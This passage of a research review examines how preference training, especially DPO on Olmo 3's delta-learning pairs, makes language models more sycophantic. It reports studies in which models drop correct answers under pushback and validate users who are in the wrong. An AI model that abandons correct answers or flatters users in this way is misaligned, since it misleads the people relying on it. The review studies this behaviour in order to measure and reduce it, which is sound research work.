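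But the three datasets differ in much more than their instructions. A factual claim appears in 92% of the graded examples from HH-RLHF and 59% of those from Community Alignment, which has far more claims about morality and about the users themselves. The datasets also used different models to write the answers and different people to judge them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, provides subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity because the full sample was uneven; 69% of the Indian annotators, for example, were men. Three people who wrote the audit also worked on Community Alignment, the dataset with the smallest gap.

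Community Alignment's near-zero average also hides preferences in both directions. Among annotators in the United States, the gap was +10.1 for invalid factual claims and −14.2 for contested claims about the user's own character or abilities. These groups contain only 375 and 267 pairs, but the first result is a reason not to treat the whole dataset as free of sycophancy. That result also makes the labelling protocol less likely to be the only explanation for the small average.

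If the conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* is right, the bias should be stronger in Chatbot Arena, whose users label answers to their own prompts. Its gap for invalid moral claims is far larger than HH-RLHF's, but across all claims its voters chose the wrongly agreeing answer slightly less often than HH-RLHF's crowdworkers did. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for shifts in the rater's own state, another influence on labels. To separate these causes, researchers would need both prompt authors and strangers to label the same pairs under several sets of instructions.

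### How sound labels could still teach too much agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset with many correct users may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward. When the user is right, the truthful answer also agrees with the user, so a pair that favours it is equally consistent with rewarding accuracy and with rewarding agreement. Only pairs in which the user is mistaken can distinguish the two.

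Suppose users are right in 80% of the prompts, and judges prefer the agreeing answer in 65% of those cases. Users are wrong in the other 20%, and judges prefer the correction in 60% of those cases. These labels favour the better answer in both groups.

A policy that can tell the groups apart learns to correct mistaken users. At beta = 0.1, its ideal rate of agreement with false claims falls from 30% to 0.7%. A policy that can't tell them apart can only fit the overall preference for agreement, which is

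0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 40% = 60%.

Its ideal rate of agreement rises from 30% to 96% on every prompt, including those where judges preferred the correction. Real models fall in between, and the risk should be greatest when a model has trouble recognising that a claim is false.

The audit's proposed remedy is to reweight the data by validity, openness and content before training. If users were mistaken in half the prompts in this example, the overall preference for agreement would fall to 52.5%, and the undiscerning policy would agree 54% of the time instead of 96%. But it would still agree equally often with users who were right and users who were wrong. Reweighting reduces the pressure to agree, but the model also has to learn to recognise mistakes.

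### From labels to a trained model

Bhattacharjee and colleagues state that they audited the labels without training models on them, and *ELEPHANT* did not train models on the datasets it audited either. Sharma and colleagues, however, optimised answers against the Claude 2 reward model, which had learned partly from the HH-RLHF data they analysed. Best-of-N selection made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake, but during Claude 2's reinforcement learning the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to slant its feedback towards their preferences. Optimising against the same reward model therefore had opposite effects on repeating mistakes, though the optimisation methods and starting models differed. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the preference labels can't be its only source.

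In 80% to 87% of the audited pairs, the two answers received the same verdict on inappropriate agreement, so these pairs count as neutral in an audit. Training on them with DPO could still change how often a model agrees, just as training on pairs of refusals made models refuse less often.

The audits also cover mostly human choices, whereas many DPO datasets use answers and labels produced by models. Those labels can carry different biases, and even if they are neutral, a policy may still pick up a bias from the answers themselves. Blank and colleagues examined this possibility by auditing the Olmo 3 pairs and training on them.

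## Controlled training runs: sycophancy passed on by the models that wrote the answers

Language models wrote and ranked most of the preference pairs for Olmo 3. Blank and colleagues found that DPO on those pairs more than doubled how often the 7-billion-parameter model dropped a correct answer under pressure, although the labels rarely favoured agreeing with a mistaken user. They traced much of the increase to a difference between the models that wrote the chosen and rejected answers.

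### Pairs from a strong and a weak model

About half the Olmo 3 pairs come from a method called delta learning. In each of these pairs, a strong model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen answer, and a much weaker one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. Nobody compared the two answers, so the label shows only which model wrote each one.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if it could already write better ones itself. In a simple test, they counted the bold section headings in answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which averaged 5.9 per answer before training.

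| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the answers it was shown. With DPO, the model learned that more headings were better and used far more than either answer in the preference pair, until almost every word was a heading.

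The same approach works for general ability. Geng and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which was built with much stronger models and GPT-4o as a judge, raised the score to 63.0.

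Ettinger and colleagues adopted delta learning for Olmo 3 because further SFT on Qwen3-32B's reasoning made their reasoning model worse. The same answers became useful once they paired them with worse ones. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, the DPO stage raised the score on a maths benchmark from 65.1 to 79.6, so the pairs that increased the model's sycophancy also improved its maths.

The chat model's dataset has about 125,000 delta-learning pairs and 125,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1 ranked answers from a pool of 23 open models. Another 10,000 pairs cover conversations with several turns.

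### The test and the rise at the DPO stage

Blank and colleagues drew their 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school and professional knowledge. MMLU has 14,042 test questions, 1,032 of which all 49 checkpoints in the study answered correctly. These questions tend to be easy, since even a model with 0.6 billion parameters got them right.

The 11 challenges range from "Are you sure?" to "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong." None includes an alternative answer. The model must reply with a single letter, and its sycophancy rate is the share of replies that switch to a wrong option.

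The average rate rose from 12.5% after SFT to 31.6% after DPO, and the final reinforcement learning stage barely changed it. Rates varied widely between challenges, from 0% to 65% before DPO and from 0% to 92% afterwards.

Six further challenges named a wrong option, for example "No, the answer is B." The SFT model already gave in to these 97.5% of the time, and the DPO model did so 96.7% of the time. DPO therefore made the model give in more often to vague pushback, but not to challenges that named a wrong answer. Blank and colleagues say the extra challenges don't affect their conclusions because models mostly keep the same ranking, but the two models behind the delta-learning pairs don't, as the next comparison shows.

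| | Challenges naming no answer | Challenges naming a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (wrote the chosen answers) | 13.6% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (wrote the rejected answers) | 0.6% | 59.1% |

The small model almost never changes its answer (0.6%) unless the user supplies a new one, in which case it changes more often than the large model. The low rate probably reflects a tendency to repeat its previous answer more than confidence in the facts.

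### Retraining with other writers

Blank and colleagues also trained the SFT model on each half of the dataset alone. The GPT-judged pairs raised its sycophancy rate to 21.1%, an increase less than half as large as the one from the full dataset. The delta-learning pairs raised it to 35% according to the main text, or 38.1% according to the appendix, which is the source of the other exact rates here.

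They then kept the delta-learning prompts and had nine models from three families write new answers. This gave 15 new datasets. In each, one model wrote all the chosen answers and another from the same family wrote all the rejected ones. The table shows some of the results. The log-ratio here is the natural logarithm of the chosen writer's sycophancy rate divided by the rejected writer's.

| Chosen writer (its rate) | Rejected writer (its rate) | Log-ratio of rates | Trained model's rate |
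|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 2.2 | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (26.3%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 0.1 | 21.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 0.2 | 6.6% |
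| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The first and last rows use the same answers with the labels swapped. The original labels tripled the sycophancy rate and the swapped ones almost eliminated it, so the cause can't be the prompts or preference training in general. But the model trained on the swapped labels still gave in to 82% of the challenges that named a wrong option. Its accuracy on all of MMLU also fell from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because it often ran out of space before giving an answer.

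Across the datasets, the log-ratio explains 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates (R² = 0.76). Blank and colleagues conclude that the trained model picks up the difference in sycophancy between the two writers.

A difference in capability could also explain these results, because in these families the more sycophantic writer is often the more capable one. Across the 16 single-writer datasets, including the original, the rates in the appendix give an R² of 0.80 for the gap between the two writers' MMLU accuracy and 0.77 for the log-ratio. Both correlations depend heavily on Qwen3-0.6B. Without its six datasets, R² drops to about 0.4 for the accuracy gap and 0.2 for the log-ratio.

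Two pairs of writers help to separate the explanations, but their results conflict. OLMo 2 32B is more accurate than OLMo 2 7B but less sycophantic, and preferring its answers led to less sycophancy than the reverse, as Blank and colleagues would predict. Qwen3-14B is also more accurate and slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, yet preferring its answers doubled the rate while the reverse halved it. I think the swap shows convincingly that the choice of writers matters. It is less clear that DPO passes on the writers' sycophancy rather than some other difference between strong and weak models. A good test would use two versions of one model that are equally capable but differ in sycophancy.

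Blank and colleagues repeated the main comparison from a different starting point. The released Tülu 3 model became slightly less sycophantic at its DPO stage. When they replaced the answers in its preference data with answers to the same prompts from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, DPO instead raised the sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 27.0%.

### Why DPO learns the difference between the writers

Take two answers to a prompt, a and b. Model C wrote one and model R wrote the other, but we don't know which. If p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the two models give to an answer, the chance that C wrote a is

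p_C(a) p_R(b) / [p_C(a) p_R(b) + p_C(b) p_R(a)].

Dividing the top and bottom by p_C(a) p_R(b) turns this into

σ(s(a) − s(b)), where s(y) = log(p_C(y) / p_R(y)).

In delta learning, C's answer is always the chosen one, so this is also the chance that a is the chosen answer. It has exactly the form of the Bradley–Terry model, with s as the reward. The reward that best explains the labels is therefore the logarithm of the two writers' density ratio, as Blank and colleagues state. Putting it into the formula for the best policy gives

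π*(y) = π_ref(y) × (p_C(y) / p_R(y))^(1/β) / Z.

An answer gains probability if it is more typical of C than of R. Any difference between the two can have this effect, including differences in accuracy, length, frequently used phrases and responses to pushback.

Suppose the dataset contained pushback prompts, and each reply either gave in or held firm. Qwen3-32B's odds of giving in are 26 times those of Qwen3-0.6B. At beta = 1, the best policy would multiply the reference model's odds by 26, raising its rate of giving in from 12.5% to 79%. With the labels swapped, it would divide the odds by 26, lowering the rate to 0.5%. The real models ended at 38.1% and 0.6%, respectively.

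This also explains how the trained model could become almost three times as sycophantic as Qwen3-32B. Like the model that learned to write 81 headings, it moved in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected answers and went past the chosen writer's level.

However, the derivation covers only answers to the training prompts, which include almost no pushback. The trained model must have extended a difference it learned elsewhere to a situation it had hardly seen in DPO. The formula does not guarantee this, and Blank and colleagues use the ratio of the writers' sycophancy rates only as an approximation.

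A proof by Geng and colleagues suggests how it could happen. They study logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight for each input feature. A student learns to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a weaker teacher. On average, each update adds to the student's weights a multiple of

θ_C/‖θ_C‖ − θ_R/‖θ_R‖,

the difference between the two teachers' weights after scaling both to length one. Mistakes that the teachers share cancel out. What remains points partly towards the correct classifier, because C is closer to it than R is. With more than 2,000 features, a student that is 80% accurate would improve with at least 90% of teacher pairs that are 70% and 60% accurate.

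The update applies to every input, including those outside the training data. If the stronger teacher differs from the weaker one in some unwanted way, the update includes that difference too. A language model is far more complicated, but it also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a similar transfer is plausible.

### How loose the hold of the reference model was

Blank and colleagues kept the Olmo 3 training settings, with a beta of 5, a learning rate of one millionth and a single pass through the data. The appendix lists the loss as "dpo_norm", the token-averaged version described earlier, so for a 200-token answer this beta is equivalent to 0.025 in ordinary DPO. The constraint towards the reference model was therefore looser than at the usual 0.1, although a beta of 5 looks much tighter, and the formula above applies only approximately.

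### Imitation and other losses

If the trained model had only copied the chosen answers, SFT on those answers should have had the same effect as DPO. Blank and colleagues compared the two on the full Olmo 3 dataset and also tried six other preference losses. Two of the six are versions of Anchored Preference Optimisation (APO), and KTO uses individual answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs.

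| Training on the full dataset | Sycophancy rate | Second replies with no readable answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 12.5% | 2% |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3% | 0% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 6% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% | 11% |
| KTO | 33.6% | 14% |
| SimPO | 39.2% | 7% |
| IPO | 42.4% | 27% |
| ORPO | 44.1% | 0.1% |
| APO-Down | 44.5% | 49% |

SFT produced an increase 46% as large as DPO's, so imitation accounts for some of the effect. All six losses that also train against rejected answers matched or exceeded DPO's increase. The result for APO-Down is hard to interpret because nearly half of its second replies contained no readable answer, and it reproduced only 55% of its correct first answers.

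ORPO and SimPO, the two losses without a reference model, ended well above DPO. DPO's reference model may have limited the increase, but the settings differ too much to tell. ORPO, for example, used eight times DPO's learning rate. The IPO run may not have tested the finite-target loss described earlier, because the paper cites a different method with the same initials.

### What the pairs contain

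The sycophancy does not appear to come from examples of giving in within the dataset. Blank and colleagues searched the 10,000 multi-turn pairs for phrases in which a user corrects the model. A broad search found 2,453 candidates, a narrower one left 257, and an automated grader judged that only 11 of these concerned facts. In those 11, the user was usually asking for missing facts, and both answers complied.

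They then tested the explanation in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that labels reward agreement more generally. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 the last user message and both answers from each of 259,786 pairs, without showing it which answer was chosen. It labelled whether the user expressed a position, whether that position was true, and how far each answer endorsed it.

Chosen answers agreed with the user no more often (5.9%) than rejected ones (6.4%). The next table covers pairs in which exactly one answer agreed.

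| User's position | Pairs | Agreeing answer was chosen |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1,481 | 87.3% |
| Can't be verified | 822 | 49.6% |
| False | 3,761 | 10.6% |
| All, including unclassified | 9,895 | 34.3% |

These labels are much better than the human ones in the previous section, where answers that wrongly agreed won 50% to 58% of such comparisons. Here they won 10.6%, which should make a model less likely to endorse false claims, according to the theory of label bias. DPO still made the model more likely to abandon correct answers.

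This is good evidence that clean labels don't guarantee a model that defends its earlier answers. It doesn't refute the theory, because the audit measured agreement with positions users stated, while the test measured whether a model defends its own earlier answer. A model could improve on the first measure and get worse on the second, and Blank and colleagues don't report testing the first.

### Attempts to filter out the signal

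Blank and colleagues next looked for a small set of training pairs that might be responsible, using probe-based data attribution, which compares patterns in a model's internal activations. They measured how the activations changed between the SFT and DPO models on the pushback test. For each training pair, they also measured how the SFT model's activations differed between the chosen and rejected answers. A pair is a possible cause if its difference points in the same direction as the overall change.

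Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspect pairs did not reduce sycophancy. In earlier work by Xiao and Aranguri, removing 30,000 pairs with the same method had cut a different unwanted behaviour by 63%.

A second method, logit-linear selection, selects pairs that would act like a hidden instruction. Blank and colleagues instructed the SFT model "You yield to social pressure" and told it to change disputed answers. They then scored each pair by how much more the instruction raised the probability of the chosen answer than of the rejected one. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring delta-learning pairs increased sycophancy by less than three percentage points, if at all, compared with training on 25,000 random pairs. The same selection did make the model more sycophantic when applied to an older preference dataset.

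These runs come closest to the missing test of how beta affects sycophancy, because they varied beta between 0.04 and 1. But they used only the first 20 tokens of each answer for training, and the reported results compare selected pairs with random pairs, not different values of beta.

The rise in sycophancy with the amount of data, mentioned earlier, was also steady:

| Random delta-learning pairs | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
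|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 14.3% | 17.9% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 33.0% |

Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. The two failed searches support this, although both methods could have missed the right pairs. The steady rise in sycophancy is weaker support, because if only 1% of pairs carried the signal, a random half of the dataset would still contain about half of those pairs, and sycophancy could rise just as smoothly.

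They also infer that a developer could delete more than 70% of the dataset without reducing sycophancy. This depends on which pairs remain. Deleting all the delta-learning pairs and keeping the GPT-judged ones removes less than half of the dataset but lowers the sycophancy rate from 31.6% to 21.1%. Unlike the earlier filtering by content, which failed, this method selects pairs by which models wrote the answers.

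### Choosing the writers

Blank and colleagues suggest taking the chosen and rejected answers from models with similar rates of sycophancy. They say a developer could do this by having a judge pick answers from a large pool of models, so that no single model dominates either the chosen or the rejected answers.

Their own results show that matching the rates may not be enough. The two Llama writers in the table, with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters, have almost the same rate, but training on their answers still raised sycophancy from 12.5% to 21.9%.

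Closing the gap in ability between the writers as well could lose what DPO is meant to teach. Geng and colleagues compared all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and found that benchmark scores rose with the gap in quality. The benefit levelled off at a gap of about 0.55 on a five-point scale, so a developer may not need writers as far apart as Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. Two pairings of very strong writers made the model worse. In those runs, the chosen answers became less likely along with the rejected ones, which is the displacement described earlier.

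Blank and colleagues list three limits to their study. It covers only the OLMo and Tülu families, the trained models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the only test is pushback on multiple-choice questions. Their error margins also reflect only the number of test replies, not how much the rates would vary if someone repeated the training.

### Models aligned to political groups

In the delta-learning pairs, one model wrote the preferred answer and another wrote the rejected one. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, used pairs in which one model wrote both answers, so a difference between writers cannot explain any change in sycophancy. They aimed to make models express the opinions of particular groups of Americans, including Democrats and Republicans.

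The datasets were built from Pew Research Center survey questions. A language model rewrote each question as a chat message and wrote replies arguing for the different survey answers. In each group's dataset, the chosen reply argued for that group's most common answer and the rejected reply argued for another answer. The Democrat and Republican datasets each had 28,170 pairs and used the same questions.

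Zhao and colleagues applied three methods to four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: DPO with beta at 0.1, SFT on the chosen replies, and, with no training, a one-line instruction telling the model which group its user belonged to. They then tested the models on factual questions that contained no information about the user's politics, although the instruction stayed in place for the prompted models.

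The table averages their results over the four models. The third column gives the accuracy lost when a user doubts the right answer or suggests a wrong one. The last column gives the share of all questions on which a model changed a correct answer to a wrong one after being asked "Are you sure?"

| Group and method | Matches the group's most common opinion | Accuracy lost (points) | Correct answers dropped |
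|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat, instruction | 42% | 3.6 | 13% |
| Democrat, SFT | 46% | 11.2 | 13% |
| Democrat, DPO | 53% | 4.3 | 10% |
| Republican, instruction | 38% | 2.3 | 13% |
| Republican, SFT | 39% | 6.5 | 13% |
| Republican, DPO | 42% | 5.7 | 13% |

Before DPO or the instruction was applied, the models matched Democrats' most common opinion 40% of the time and Republicans' 35%. DPO improved the match far more than the instruction did, particularly for Democrats. Across all 13 groups in the study, including income and education groups, the two methods shifted sycophancy by broadly similar amounts. But the instruction was a single line of text, which is a weak form of prompting, and Zhao and colleagues treat it only as a minimum.

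DPO also matched group opinions better than SFT in 83% of comparisons and generally changed sycophancy less. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the reference model kept DPO closer to the starting point. They did not test this, and SFT used twice the learning rate.

The ranking of SFT and DPO is the reverse of what Blank and colleagues found, possibly because DPO had no difference between writers to learn. The amount of training may also matter, since 20,000 delta-learning pairs had raised sycophancy by only about five points.

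Some of the shifts are not sycophancy. On Reddit posts where the forum had condemned the poster, DPO made the Democrat-aligned versions of three of the four models more validating of the poster, and the Republican-aligned versions of all four less validating. In one post, a father had stopped his daughter from joining an astronomy club. The Democrat-aligned model called him a concerned parent but questioned his decision, while the Republican-aligned model sided with him less warmly. The Democrat-aligned reply scored higher for validation, although it disagreed with him more. Zhao and colleagues accept that such scores partly reflect the values a model has absorbed. They also trained each model only once, so small differences between groups may be due to chance.

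## Observation of released checkpoints: which training stage adds sycophancy

Checkpoints that developers release after each training stage show how sycophancy changed during real model development. They are weaker evidence about causes than controlled runs, because the data, the loss and the number of steps all change between stages.

### Nine comparisons

*Don't Blame The Preferences*, by Yang and colleagues, reports such measurements for three model families: OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters), Tülu 3 (8 billion) and SmolLM3 (3 billion). The first two use DPO, while SmolLM3 uses APO, a related loss. The tests were SycEval (in which a user disputes a correct answer), the opinion questions by Perez and colleagues, and *ELEPHANT*. The table gives scores in per cent, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

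| Test | Model | Base | SFT | After preference training | Change from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | −5.4 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | +3.3 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | −5.8 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 0.0 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | +2.2 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | +7.2 |
| *ELEPHANT* | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | −2.4 |
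| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | +4.0 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | −0.8 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The SFT checkpoints already had at least 92% of the score measured after preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

The results are less favourable to DPO than to preference training in general. DPO raised the score in four of its six comparisons, including all three for OLMo 3, whereas preference training never raised it in SmolLM3, the one family that didn't use DPO. But the average change over the six DPO comparisons is only +1.7 points. The 92% figure depends on the baseline. A model that ignored the user would score 50% on the opinion questions, and after SFT Tülu 3 already had 83% of its later excess over that score.

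SFT did not always add the most sycophancy, either. On SycEval, it lowered the scores of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Mid-training cut SmolLM3's score from 65.9% to 24.5%, and SFT then raised it to 53.4%. OLMo 3's largest rise on the opinion questions, 11.7 points, came in the final reinforcement learning stage, after DPO. SFT did add the most to the *ELEPHANT* scores, for example 31 points in OLMo 3. But the base models are hard to compare with later checkpoints on this test, because their scores come only from the 15% to 48% of replies that a judge model rated coherent and relevant.

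The *ELEPHANT* results also include larger changes than the averages show. In the next table, the first four rows cover 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum judged to be in the wrong, and the last covers 1,591 quarrels told from both sides. Only the first row is included in the averages above.

| | OLMo 3, SFT | OLMo 3, DPO | Tülu 3, SFT | Tülu 3, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the poster | 74.0% | 87.6% | 55.6% | 51.1% |
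| Avoids direct guidance | 65.8% | 83.9% | 67.2% | 82.8% |
| Accepts the poster's assumptions | 87.7% | 70.5% | 92.5% | 91.0% |
| Clears the poster when asked for a verdict | 88.4% | 90.6% | 95.2% | 99.1% |
| Clears both sides of the same quarrel | 81.1% | 87.6% | 97.5% | 99.4% |

DPO made OLMo 3 warmer and more evasive, but more likely to question the poster's account. An average over such measures can stay almost the same while the model's advice changes a lot.

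### A sycophantic direction in the training data

Yang and colleagues also tried to find out which training data causes sycophancy. They showed each final model 450 of the opinion questions twice, once followed by the letter that agrees with the user and once by the other letter. They then took the average difference between the two sets of internal activations as a direction that should correspond to agreeing.

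As a check, they added the direction to the activations while each model answered 20 prompts that sought approval for weak work, false beliefs or dubious plans. At full strength, a judge's sycophancy score out of 100 rose from 23.0 to 49.5 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu 3. For OLMo 3 it barely changed, from 27.2 to 28.0.

They then passed samples of each training dataset through the model and measured how far the activations pointed along this direction. A score of zero is the average for that family's training data.

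| | SFT answers | Chosen answers | Chosen minus rejected | SFT examples seen per preference pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | +0.025 | +0.025 | +0.025 | 43 |
| OLMo 3 | +0.052 | +0.066 | +0.020 | 17 |
| Tülu 3 | +0.014 | +0.001 | +0.021 | 7 |

SFT and preference data had similar scores in two of the families, and preference data scored higher in OLMo 3. But the models saw far more SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues infer that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

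Exposure is a reasonable measure for SFT, which imitates every answer it sees. DPO learns from the difference between two answers, and that difference favours the sycophantic direction, because chosen answers scored above rejected ones in all three families. The volume of data is a poor guide to how strong the effect will be. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, the effect on sycophancy reversed even though the text stayed the same.

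The gap between chosen and rejected answers doesn't predict the benchmark results, because it is nearly the same in all three families, while the SycEval score rose in one and fell in two. In OLMo 3 the median gap is zero, so the typical pair doesn't favour the direction. This fits Blank and colleagues' earlier audit of the same pairs, which found that chosen answers agreed with users no more often than rejected ones.

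The direction may partly measure tone. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of school maths problems about invented people, such as a beef farmer who weighs his herd to check a news report. Solutions to such problems are unlikely to teach flattery, but Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring data tends to contain named individuals and cheerful words. The steering check was also weakest in OLMo 3, the family in which DPO raised all three benchmark scores.

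A more basic problem, which Yang and colleagues raise, is that other language models wrote much of the SFT data, and those models had usually been through preference training. If such a model had learned to agree too readily, and training on its answers passed on that tendency, researchers comparing checkpoints would attribute the sycophancy to SFT even though it began with the other model's preference training.

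As a first check, they scored 1,000 pairs of human-written Reddit replies, which came out well below both kinds of training data. Human and model writing differ in style, so the comparison within pairs is more informative. The reply that Reddit users preferred scored higher by 0.006 to 0.010 on average, but in only 52% to 53% of pairs. This suggests at most a weak human preference for the direction. The comparison can't measure how much sycophancy the SFT data inherited from the models that wrote it.

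### Two measurements of the same OLMo 3 checkpoints

Yang et al. and Blank et al. both tested the released SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 under pushback. The table compares their results, given as the percentage of correct answers that turned into wrong ones.

| | Blank: no answer named | Blank: wrong answer named | SycEval, all | SycEval, maths | SycEval, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
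| OLMo 3, SFT | 12.5 | 97.5 | 60.5 | 46.9 | 86.7 |
| OLMo 3, DPO | 31.6 | 96.7 | 63.8 | 53.5 | 82.2 |
| Tülu 3, SFT | 11.4 | 71.4 | 50.9 | 27.6 | 79.6 |
| Tülu 3, DPO | 7.0 | 61.2 | 45.1 | 23.0 | 69.9 |

For Tülu 3, every column shows a fall, which is good evidence that DPO doesn't always make models give way more often. For OLMo 3, both studies report a rise on their main measure, of 19 points in one and 3.3 in the other. The smaller rise is only just distinguishable from chance, because each SycEval score has a margin of error of about two points. That rise would be about one point if the maths and medical questions counted equally.

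The most important difference between the two studies is probably what the user says. In the main test by Blank and colleagues, the user names no answer. In SycEval, the user always names a specific wrong answer, and sometimes supports it with a claim to expertise, an invented explanation or a fake citation. The second column shows no rise for OLMo 3 either, so the two studies largely agree when the user sends the same kind of message.

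The measured effect of DPO depends on how an objection is worded, even when the objection names no answer. Of the 11 such objections that Blank and colleagues used, one never changed the model's answer at either stage, while the rate for another rose from 10.3% to 59.5%. For five of the 11, the rate rose by less than ten points. A researcher who had used only one of those five would have reported a small effect of DPO.

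The starting level explains only part of the rest. A score that is already high has little room to rise, which applies to the 97.5% in the second column and perhaps to the medical questions, but not to SycEval as a whole. DPO multiplied OLMo 3's odds of giving in to an unspecific objection by 3.2. The same multiplier would have raised the SycEval rate from 60.5% to 83%, and the rate on maths from 46.9% to 74%. The actual rates were 63.8% and 53.5%, so DPO had a smaller effect on these challenges even though there was room for a larger one.

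The answer format may also explain part of why OLMo 3 gave in to a named wrong answer less often on SycEval than in the letter-only test. SycEval allowed replies of up to 756 tokens, enough for the model to rework a maths problem and notice that the user is wrong. However, the two tests also used different questions, and neither study varied reply length separately.

SycEval also chooses its questions differently from the test by Blank and colleagues. It starts from 500 maths and 500 medical questions and keeps those that the checkpoint under test answers correctly, so the SFT and DPO models were tested on partly different questions. If DPO enables a model to barely solve some harder problems, those problems join the test and their answers are easy to overturn. This would raise the score even if the model treated users the same way as before. OLMo 3 improved a great deal at maths during the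 DPO stage, so this could explain some of its 6.6-point rise in score on the maths questions.

Finally, half of the SycEval challenges come before the question instead of after the model's answer. The user writes, in effect, "Note: the answer to the following question is 12", so the model has no earlier answer to change.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, including Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 but not OLMo 3, on multiple-choice questions. Every base model already shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But base models largely kept their answers when a user merely objected, whereas every post-trained checkpoint dropped its answers more often than its base model did. They cite an exception, a study by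 Genadi and colleagues in which base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters gave in to a bare challenge about half the time.

On this account, SycEval mostly measures a tendency that models acquire in pre-training, and Blank and colleagues' main test measures one that they acquire later. That would explain why base models score so high on SycEval, and why DPO can greatly change one score while barely changing the other. Yao and colleagues also found that when an objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. This fits the 97.5% rate on Blank and colleagues' easy questions.

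Their method shows that a count of changed answers can miss an increase in the user's influence. They measure a model's lead, the log-odds of its own answer against the one the user suggests, and the push, the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. The answer can flip to the suggested one only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a model has a lead of 3 and a suggestion pushes it by 2. If training raises the lead to 5 and the push to 4, the model still keeps its answer, although the user's influence has doubled. Post-training tends to make models more confident, so the user's opinion may carry more weight after the DPO stage even if the count of changed answers stays level or falls.

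The remaining uncertainty about OLMo 3 would be fairly easy to resolve. Researchers could give both checkpoints the same maths questions, ask for full solutions, and then send two sets of objections, naming a wrong answer in one set but not in the other.

### Valid corrections

SycEval's changes from wrong to right help to show whether a falling score means better judgement or just stubbornness.

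| | Right to wrong, SFT | Right to wrong, DPO | Wrong to right, SFT | Wrong to right, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 60.5% | 63.8% | 76.4% | 71.2% |
| Tülu 3 | 50.9% | 45.1% | 70.0% | 78.5% |

After DPO, Tülu 3 accepted wrong answers less often and right answers more often. Most of the increase for right answers came from maths, where acceptance rose from 43.3% to 73.5%. OLMo 3 got slightly worse on both counts. The two halves of the test use different questions, so the gap between them isn't an exact measure of judgement. But the Tülu 3 result is hard to explain as a general reluctance to change answers, and is the best sign in these data that DPO can make a model respond more sensibly to disagreement.

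### Which questions a model gives way on

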